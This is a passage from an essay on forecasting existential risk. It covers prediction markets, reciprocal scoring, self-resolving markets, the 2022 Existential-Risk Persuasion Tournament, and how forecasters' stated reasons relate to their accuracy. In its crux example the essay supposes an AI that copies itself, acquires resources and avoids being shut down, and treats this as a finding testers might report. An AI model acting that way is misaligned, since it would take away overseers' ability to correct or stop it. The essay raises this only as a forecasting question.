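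Randomising the decision would break the link with any common cause. *Securities Based Decision Markets* notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honesty. A suitable random rule can, even if it usually picks the best option. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the organisers refund all bets and decide as they like. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. A health agency could use this method to test two ways of screening for new viruses. But nobody should toss a coin to decide whether to fight a nuclear power, and Dynomight makes the same point about the no-fly zone.

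### Which causes leave something to settle

Contracts on precursors are the only way of dividing the risk that can pay traders and let others check the result within a few years. They work best for natural pandemics, because smaller ones are fairly common. Samotsvety's forecasters counted four pandemics in the past century that met their threshold of a million deaths in a year. That implies about a 34% chance per decade, though their final estimate was 22%. A market on such pandemics would settle often enough for people to notice if its prices were regularly too high.

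Traders could bet on the use of a single nuclear weapon or on one of Armstrong's near misses, but there is little history to show how such events escalate, since the only wartime nuclear attacks took place in 1945, when only one country had the bomb. They could also bet on AI accidents, escapes and misuse, but these smaller events can't settle what the Ragnarök forecasters disagree about most, which is how far an AI catastrophe would go.

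## Scoring forecasts of events that nobody can check afterwards

Nobody can learn how severe an AI catastrophe would be in time to use the answer. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward forecasters without waiting for the event, mostly by comparing their forecasts with one another.

### What a bettor can and can't confirm

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) first distinguishes two kinds of claim. "Bob will die" is verifiable, because people will eventually find out if it is true. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, because people will find out if it is false, though no amount of waiting can prove it true. A contract on Bob's death can pay a dollar when he dies. The paper describes a contract on his immortality that pays the dollar immediately and requires the holder to return it if Bob dies.

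"Humanity will go extinct by the end of 2100" resembles the claim that Bob is immortal, because anyone alive on 1 January 2101 can refute it but nobody can ever confirm it to a bettor. The kind of contract used for Bob's immortality also works here. Suppose Elena, who puts the chance of extinction at 40%, pays 40 cents for a contract that gives her a dollar at once, which she must return if humanity survives. In effect, she borrows 60 cents and promises to repay a dollar. This is Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet in another form, and interest distorts the contract's price in the same way. At 4% a year, even someone certain that humanity will survive would pay about 94 cents for it.

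Some claims, such as that civilisation will permanently collapse, can never be confirmed or refuted, because a collapsed civilisation might still recover and a working one might still collapse. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose turning this claim into a game. The trader who holds YES names a date by which the collapse will have begun, say 2060. The opponent then names a later date, say 2150, and wins if civilisation is working on that date. People can check the result if any are alive in 2150 and still care about the bet. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that the price of playing such a game need not equal the probability a trader assigns to the claim.

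### Predicting other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal scoring* rates forecasts without using the outcome. In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring*, the organiser recruits forecasters with good records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error.

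Suppose one team's members put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, 1% and 4%, and the other team's members put it at 1%, 3% and 6%. The medians are 1% and 3%. Each person starts with $100 and loses $4 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median. On the first team, the answer of 4% is one point away from 3% and earns $96, while 1% earns $84 and 0.5% earns $75. On the second team, 1% earns the full $100, 3% earns $84 and 6% earns nothing. The organiser can pay everyone the same day because the payments depend only on the teams' answers.

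When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other's answers, their accuracy depends on what they expect the others to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. But they can converge on other answers too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, none can gain by changing their answer alone.

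The paper avoids this problem by assuming that one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does serious work reaches the same number. Then only a forecast of 500 million can win. The last assumption is doubtful for extinction, since people who have studied the subject for years still disagree by a factor of ten.

A forecaster might also know something that the other team doesn't. If she has found an important article in a language that few people read, she scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. However, the person who finds it must still persuade much of the team before the median moves. The organiser also has to stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers, for example by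 keeping team membership secret.

None of these precautions helps when both teams make the same mistake. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 10%, but everyone has read the same report and says 1%. They all earn $100, while anyone who worked out the correct answer would be nine percentage points away from everyone else and earn nothing. The paper's mathematical model rules this out by assuming that each person's evidence, though imprecise, is right on average.

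### How well reciprocal scoring has worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that they could check within weeks. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some participants could win a bonus for coming close to the outcome and others for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, while bonuses went to randomly chosen members of a control group. The median error was below the control group's average by 0.53 standard deviations for people scored on the outcome, 0.52 for people scored against the panel and 0.34 for the control group itself. On a broader measure that included each person's stated range of uncertainty, scoring on the outcome worked slightly better.

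This experiment is good evidence that people will try about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match the facts. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the outcome, so the experiment can't show what happens when nobody's forecasts will ever be checked against an outcome, as with extinction.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two independent teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under thirteen policies. Most of the policies would never be tried, so most of the estimates could never be checked. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast deaths without any new policy, which people could check later, and those forecasts were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. Their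 median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country reported almost 317,000 in the first nine months.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market based on a similar idea. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own probability. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends. The organiser treats the last forecast as the outcome and pays earlier traders for moving the market towards it. The last few traders get a flat fee.

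If a trader changes the forecast from a to b, and the market ends at r, the payment is

r ln(b / a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b) / (1 − a))

Suppose Elena raises the forecast from 5% to 10%, and the organiser pays $1,000 for each unit of this score. She gains about $36 if the market ends at 12% and loses about $24 if it ends at 4%. She receives or pays the money long before 2100, so someone who expects extinction has a reason to trade. The organiser can also run the market with familiar contracts, where YES pays 12 cents if the last forecast is 12%. Fox's bet on a later forecast is similar, but in this market the last trader might arrive within days.

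An organiser who wants about forty scored traders and ten paid a flat fee would give the market a 1 in 50 chance of ending after each forecast. The scoring formula pays more when two people agree on a confident forecast than when they agree on a hesitant one, so a trader might exaggerate to pull later traders towards her view. Keeping scored traders at least ten places from the end reduces this temptation, because the later traders' own evidence dilutes her influence. If each trader has independent evidence that points the right way 72% of the time, the paper's upper limit on the shift she can expect to cause is one percentage point after 38 more traders. A one-point shift matters little for an election but could double a 1% estimate of extinction. Reducing the limit to a tenth of a point takes 59 later traders.

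Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest and the last forecaster comes far enough later in the sequence. Traders who all repeat the same number earn nothing because they never improve the forecast. This is an advantage over simply paying people to agree.

The proof depends on assumptions that are hard to accept for extinction. Traders must start from the same beliefs, understand how the others would interpret any piece of evidence, and have evidence that is independent given the true outcome. People who forecast extinction tend to read the same few reports, and nobody has observed an extinction that could show which evidence is reliable. If traders share a mistaken starting assumption, the last trader probably shares it too, and the market pays everyone who moved the forecast toward the resulting error.

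*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, is harsher and calls this kind of market a bubble "without a fundamental value". That seems too strong, since the proof does give traders a reason to be honest when its assumptions hold. But the review is right that evidence is lacking. In one market it describes, traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and the market predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the bets at the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their success doesn't show how they would have traded if they had known the bets would settle at the final prices. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call empirical tests the most important next step.

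Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose adding a chat to a play-money market of this kind. A random draw settles the market, with a final price of 12 cents giving YES a 12% chance of winning. Traders who have bought YES can therefore profit by showing others why they should buy it too, but the same incentive rewards convincing falsehoods. The paper illustrates why sharing probabilities alone may not be enough with an example of three equally likely possibilities. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so both put the first at 50%. If they share only those figures, they may assume they have ruled out the same possibility and stay at 50%. Sharing their evidence would bring them both to 100%.

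### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring for questions about extinction. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute used it in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects.

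Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a four-stage forecasting exercise. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of either superforecasters or specialists, and could revise their answers after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for another debate. Finally, the merged teams saw what other teams had written and could revise their forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

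The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For later years they used reciprocal scoring but, unlike in the 2021 version, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the specialists and superforecasters would say. Only these predictions earned money. Participants could therefore give unpopular forecasts without hurting their chances of winning, but they had no direct financial incentive to make those forecasts more accurate. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments.

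In their summary of the AI results, the institute and Rose Hadshar give the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
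| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The Ragnarök forecasts on Metaculus show a similar pattern. The superforecasters' estimates for separate causes of extinction add up to 0.47%, less than half the 1% they gave for all causes together. Medians don't have to add up, and the superforecasters may have allowed for dangers that weren't on the list. The figures for pathogens also come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing pathogens as weapons could be dangerous.

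The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%. The gap between the two groups generally widened with the severity of the outcome. For all causes together, specialists gave about twice the superforecasters' figure for a catastrophe and six times their figure for extinction. Experts gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 4%. Clancy estimates that the experts' yearly risk of extinction from new biological dangers was 140 times the superforecasters'.

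Despite this, both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. But when the organisers asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion if no one were spending anything yet, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.

### Four months of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good predictions. They did not converge, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

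The tournament participants most concerned about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say this pattern would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon.

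The format may have contributed too. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had often had conversations in which both people changed their views, but couldn't recall one in a comment thread, and would have preferred calls. Specialists also dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%).

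Reciprocal scoring seemed to offer a way to choose between the camps, because people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar notes that if people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate about the events themselves, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

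There are good reasons to be cautious about these scores. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were equally good at predicting the specialists. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose own view is close to the median. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would lower their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

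### Checking the short-term forecasts

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while specialists had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

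Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and here the specialists did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant in either group was less accurate than a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy.

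The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The specialists' better record on AI is a reason to take their expectations about AI progress more seriously, but four surprises about test scores are weak evidence about whether powerful AI will kill anyone. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

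### The estimates side by side

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so their figures are much older than the latest market prices. Hadshar also compares the tournament's forecasts with earlier estimates, including those in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. The last column converts each figure to a constant hazard rate.

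| Source | Date | What the question covers | Estimate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, any cause | 1% | 0.013% |
| Specialists | October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, any cause | 6% | 0.08% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Human extinction before 2100, any cause | 1% | 0.014% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120, any cause | 17% | 0.18% |
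| Superforecasters | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 | 10% | 0.11% |
| Manifold | June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 0.2% |

Manifold's price for AI alone is more than twice the specialists' estimate for all causes, even though a YES buyer there can't collect.

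Part of the difference between the rows comes from who answered. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider existential risk a priority. A commenter on the announcement adds that specialists willing to spend months on such a project may be unusually open to strange ideas. This kind of selection can change a median substantially. Suppose a tenth of the researchers in a field put the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. If the first group is ten times as likely to take part, it makes up just over half of the sample, and the sample's median is 20%.

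Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Ord's estimates include catastrophes that people survive, so they should be higher than estimates of extinction. The survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put extinction by 2100 at 1%, more than four times the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. Among AI experts, the figure rose from 2% to 6%. But as Hadshar quotes it, the later question asked about human extinction without limiting it to AI. The new answers match the 1% and 6% that superforecasters and specialists had given for extinction from any cause, so the change in wording, rather than the assumption about AGI, could account for much of the increase.

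The public's answers depended even more on how the institute asked, so these surveys have not measured what the public believes about extinction. According to a commenter on the announcement, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. That difference would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but personally expected it to be smaller among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions.

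The size of the disagreement also depends on the time horizon. The AI experts' estimate of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The experts' figures imply that the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, while the superforecasters' imply that it is higher after 2050. In relative terms, the two groups disagree most about 2030, the date that people can check soonest. But humanity's survival to 2031 would hardly help anyone choose between them, because both groups were at least 99.98% sure that AI would not cause extinction by then.

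## What stated reasons add to a price

Yudkowsky admitted that his 2007 market couldn't distinguish one apocalypse from another, but he expected traders to give useful answers if asked for their reasons. Forecasters call the written reasons for a forecast a *rationale*. Researchers have since compared many thousands of rationales with outcomes, though almost always on questions much easier to settle than extinction.

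### What a reason can supply

Suppose six people each borrow an ounce of gold from Clara and promise her two ounces in ten years. They all accept the same terms, but for different reasons:

| Reason given | What the borrower is betting on |
|---|---|
| "Someone will release an engineered plague." | A catastrophe that vaccines might prevent |
| "AI will make everything practically free." | A good future in which gold is worthless |
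| "I can earn 10% a year by investing the money." | Investment returns |
| "I own a gold mine, and this debt will shrink if gold gets cheaper." | Nothing: the loan is a hedge |
| "I'm 85 and have no heirs." | Their own death |
| "I want people to take AI seriously." | Publicity |

Only the first two expect an apocalypse, and only the first expects a bad one.

Real bettors have reasons like these too. Colbourn took Grilo's money mainly to signal how serious he was. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he added that he would have preferred a deadline five years away, but accepted an earlier one so that the bet would happen. The deadline, the end of 2027, was therefore not his own forecast of doom.

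A trader can also explain how the catastrophe would happen, where the date comes from and what evidence would change their estimate. Naming that evidence is especially useful when nobody can check the forecast itself. If Elena says she would halve her estimate after a successful test of some safety method, other people can run the test.

### Two traders on Manifold

In Manifold's market on extinction before 2030, jack defended a price of 14% by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts. Because he listed the steps, anyone who doubts one can replace it and recalculate. The list also shows that he took his dates for advanced AI from Metaculus. If fifty traders did the same, their agreement would be no better evidence than the one Metaculus forecast they had copied.

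Another trader replied that total extinction seemed unlikely even in a nuclear winter, and asked whether AI would kill everyone with biological weapons, nuclear weapons or something unknown. The trader put the chance of a catastrophe in the low single digits, and of extinction about ten times lower, but would give more weight to unknown dangers from superintelligence in a few decades than in the next seven years.

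The two numbers are far apart, but the reasons show that part of the disagreement is about timing. The second trader would presumably worry more if superintelligence arrived early. The reasons also show that jack's argument includes no mechanism. He also thought that markets on existential risk reward inaccurate forecasts, so he had his own reason to distrust a low price.

### Which reasons go with accurate forecasts

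These explanations help only if they are related to good judgment. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Zong, Ritter and Hovy compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters in a sample from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The accurate group wrote more (an average of 69 words and punctuation marks, compared with 47), quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language, referred more to the past and expressed more uncertainty. Using only the text, a computer model identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

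However, hedging isn't always a good sign. When Zong and colleagues compared each financial analyst's more and less accurate forecasts of company earnings, the accurate ones contained *fewer* uncertain statements. Perhaps good forecasters are cautious in general but are right more often when they feel sure. This explanation is a guess, since the study compared only 19 analysts.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for two habits in forecasters' written reasons. One is the use of a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile within about three months, one forecaster noted that the last launch of that kind had been in 2017, which is a start towards estimating how often such launches happen. Another gave a reason without a comparison class,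 writing that Kim goes to great lengths when he feels ignored. The other habit is *dialectical complexity*, weighing opposing arguments instead of listing points on one side.

Forecasters whose stated reasons used comparison classes or showed more dialectical complexity tended to be more accurate. Among 485 paid online workers, the correlations with accuracy were 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a larger set of tournaments that included superforecasters, they were 0.32 and 0.28.

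Language models can now look for many more features in forecasters' rationales. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales for sixty patterns, including statistical reasoning, overconfidence and reliance on gut feeling. They combined the scores into a measure of quality, which had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The second figure is higher because luck matters less over many questions. The correlations for earlier text-analysis methods were 0.06 and 0.39.

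The scores were better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones. Accuracy rose steeply with score within the lowest-scoring third of forecasts and hardly at all above it. A forecaster's track record was a better guide when one existed, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy in one season and the next. Nobody has a track record on extinction, so a method that needs only a paragraph of text is attractive.

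In the same tournament, human readers were worse than the language model at judging rationales. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model on the same rationales. Readers strongly favoured long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they barely penalised extreme confidence, although it was associated with less accurate forecasts. In a second dataset, however, human ratings had a slightly higher correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts than the model's ratings did (0.19 against 0.16).

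Applying these results to extinction is risky because the models learned what good reasoning looks like from questions about politics and company earnings. The phrases that Zong and colleagues' model associated with skill included "it seems unlikely" and "there is no". The researchers took the first as a sign of uncertainty, but such phrases may also mark people who correctly predicted that nothing would happen. A model that had learned to associate these phrases with skill could favour skeptics about extinction, however good or bad their arguments.

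### What traders write under a market

*StakeBench* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 560,876 comments from 2,261 settled markets on Polymarket and Manifold, and reconstructed what each commenter owned when writing. Commenters with a position in the market wrote 80.5% of the comments on Manifold but only 27.2% on Polymarket, so most of the reasons given on Polymarket come from people with no recorded money at stake.

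Even when the author of a comment holds a position, it can be hard to tell which side they are on. When they gave an answer, fifteen language models named the right side between 51% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For example, in a market on whether the United States would enter a recession, one trader noted that the gap between ten-year and two-year bond yields had "just disinverted". The trader was betting on a recession. Seven models got this right, seven said the opposite and one didn't choose. Newer models may do better, but a simple statistical classifier trained on the comments was right only 52% to 53% of the time, which suggests that many comments don't reveal which side their author is on.

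A plain statement of a position can also go out of date quickly. One Manifold trader announced spending 2,500 mana on NO, then switched to YES within 48 hours.

Comments also do little to help predict where the price will go next. Pei and colleagues found that adding the text of comments to a forecast based on commenters' positions did not clearly improve it. *The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan, 2026) studied 79 Polymarket markets on subjects other than politics. Adding the amount, tone and stance of comments to the record of past trades raised a score for predicting the direction of buying from 0.780 to 0.788, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Comments tended to turn against the leading outcome before it lost the lead, in 23 of the 27 markets where Sultan could test this, but that did not clearly help forecast when the change would come.

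These results are disappointing for anyone hoping to beat the market by reading the comments. They matter less for extinction, where the difficulty is working out what an existing price means. But they show that an observer can't reliably recover traders' reasons from what they happen to post, so someone has to ask them.

### Does sharing reasons improve forecasts?

In a *Delphi study*, panel members give their estimates and reasons separately, read one another's answers, and then revise their own. This is meant to help them learn from each other's reasons without just copying the most confident member.

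The Good Judgment Project ran the best large experiment in the research on rationales, as part of a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about fifteen, whose members had to justify their forecasts to each other. In Karvetski and colleagues' analysis, being in a team improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, twice the benefit of training. This is good evidence that working together helps, but team members also shared news and encouraged one another, so exchanging reasons may explain only part of the improvement.

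Holding forecasters accountable for their reasons did much less. The organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. These forecasters wrote about 21 more words per rationale, but their accuracy improved by only 0.04 standard deviations.

A more recent experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute is closer to a Delphi study. More than 3,000 people made forecasts alone, read and rated other people's rationales, and then forecast again. The full accuracy results had not appeared by June 2026.

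All these questions had answers within months or a few years, so participants could find out whose arguments had been good. Most of the important questions in the Persuasion Tournament had no answer that soon, and months of debate barely changed anyone's mind.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. The organisers chose participants partly for their opposing forecasts, so the size of the gap between the two groups is not evidence about opinion in general.

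The skeptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for *cruxes*. A crux is a question whose answer, usually available by 2030, would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each.

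The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small change had little to do with persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. Without those explanations, the fall would have looked like a modest effect of the debate.

To see how a crux can close a gap, suppose Elena puts the risk at 40% and Clara at 1%. The question is whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Their answers might be:

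| | Chance of such a finding | Risk if testers find it | Risk if they don't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 60% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Clara | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Elena and Clara are now 39 points apart. The gap will widen to 44.5 points if testers make the finding and narrow to 24.5 if they don't. Someone who puts the chance of the finding at 35%, halfway between Elena's and Clara's estimates, should expect an average gap of 31.5 points, about a fifth smaller than it is now. The average is smaller because Elena and Clara disagree about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same chance, the average gap would stay at 39 points, as long as Elena remained the more worried whether or not testers made the finding.

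The real participants considered a very similar question, about tests by METR (an organisation that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a group like it. It was one of the best cruxes they found, but on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't depend on anything they thought of checking by 2030.

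The worried group also found different questions informative than the skeptics did, mostly ones about research on making AI safe, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. Both sides found it informative whether people in their own camp would change their minds.

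### A disagreement about when

The reasons helped explain the gap between the groups' forecasts more than they helped close it. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

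When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable, the skeptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. These forecasts suggest that many skeptics expect serious harm from AI, but after 2100, so a market with a 2100 deadline would make them look almost unconcerned. The longer forecasts also covered milder outcomes, so timing explains only part of the difference.

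The two groups also started from different comparison classes. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group relied on the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Forecasters who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate in the tournaments, but that doesn't show which class is right for AI, and there is no past case of an AI more capable than humans to settle the question.

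Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap between their forecasts. They suggest that forecasts may depend partly on views of the world that people find hard to put into words, or on motives other than finding the truth. If so, even a sincere rationale might leave out what most influenced the forecast.

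### Why stated reasons can mislead

Traders make money by trading, and usually earn nothing for explaining prices. Tournaments have a similar problem. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that organisers need dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, which makes it hard for anyone to spend ten hours on one. Some forecasters reported spending more time preparing a talk than on a typical tournament question with a large prize. In the data behind the 2026 study by Karvetski and colleagues, about 175,000 of 424,764 rationales were one of ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast".

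People may also work out their reasons after choosing a number. The Good Judgment Project asked forecasters to tick a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated at only 0.29 with whether a computer could find one in what they had written, and the text predicted accuracy better than the ticks did. Some forecasters may have thought of past cases without mentioning them, but others probably remembered their reasoning as better than it was.

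Some traders have a motive to mislead. Someone who holds YES in an extinction market can profit only by reselling, so they may post alarming comments to attract buyers. The traders who joked in the comments on Manifold's market about the AI risk statement were instead trying to hide what they knew.

The reason traders give most often may not be the one with the most money behind it. Suppose nine traders with $10 each in the market cite fear of AI, and one with $1,000 cites fear of a plague. AI accounts for 90% of the reasons but only 8% of the money. Fear of a plague explains more of the price, although the nine may be better informed.

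### A procedure for collecting reasons

An exchange or an organiser of prepaid bets could deal with several of these problems by asking everyone the same questions when they trade.

1. **Ask for numbers first.** Traders state their own probability and divide it among causes, including "something else" and good outcomes that would also cancel the bet. The shares must add up to 100%. They then describe the mechanism in a few sentences and say where their date comes from.

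2. **Ask about the motive separately.** Traders choose from a list that includes holding to the deadline, resale, earning interest, hedging and publicity, and can select more than one.

3. **Ask what would change the number.** Each trader names an event that people could observe within about five years, its probability, and the risk with and without it. The exchange can check that these fit together. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone at 25% sees a 20% chance of news that would lower the risk to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is 25%, so the answers are consistent.

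4. **Keep the answers sealed for a few weeks.** Traders then can't copy one another or use the form to move the price. The exchange records each trader's position and stake alongside the answers, as StakeBench did for comments.

5. **Pay a random sample to answer.** The sample should include people who looked at the market and decided not to trade. Someone who fears extinction but sees no way to profit will be missing from the price, and voluntary comments may miss them too.

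6. **Publish the causes twice, by person and by money.** If a market implies a 22% risk over fifty years and traders attribute 60% of it to AI by money, AI's share is about 13 points. The exchange should publish the motives as well, but not subtract them from the price. If a third of the money is there to earn interest, removing it could move the price a lot or not at all, depending on who would trade instead.

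7. **Reward reasons separately from accuracy.** RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a small tournament that recognised one person for accuracy and another for the best rationale. A language model could filter out the weakest answers, and readers who can't see the author's name or position could judge the rest. A word limit would stop them from rewarding length.

8. **Open ordinary contracts on the events that traders name most often.** Both sides can collect on these, and the results show who understands the steps that are supposed to lead to a catastrophe.

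9. **Go back when one of those events happens.** Suppose Elena wrote that a certain test result would lower her estimate from 40% to 20%. If the result arrives and she still says 40%, she should explain why, and readers should give less weight to her original reason.
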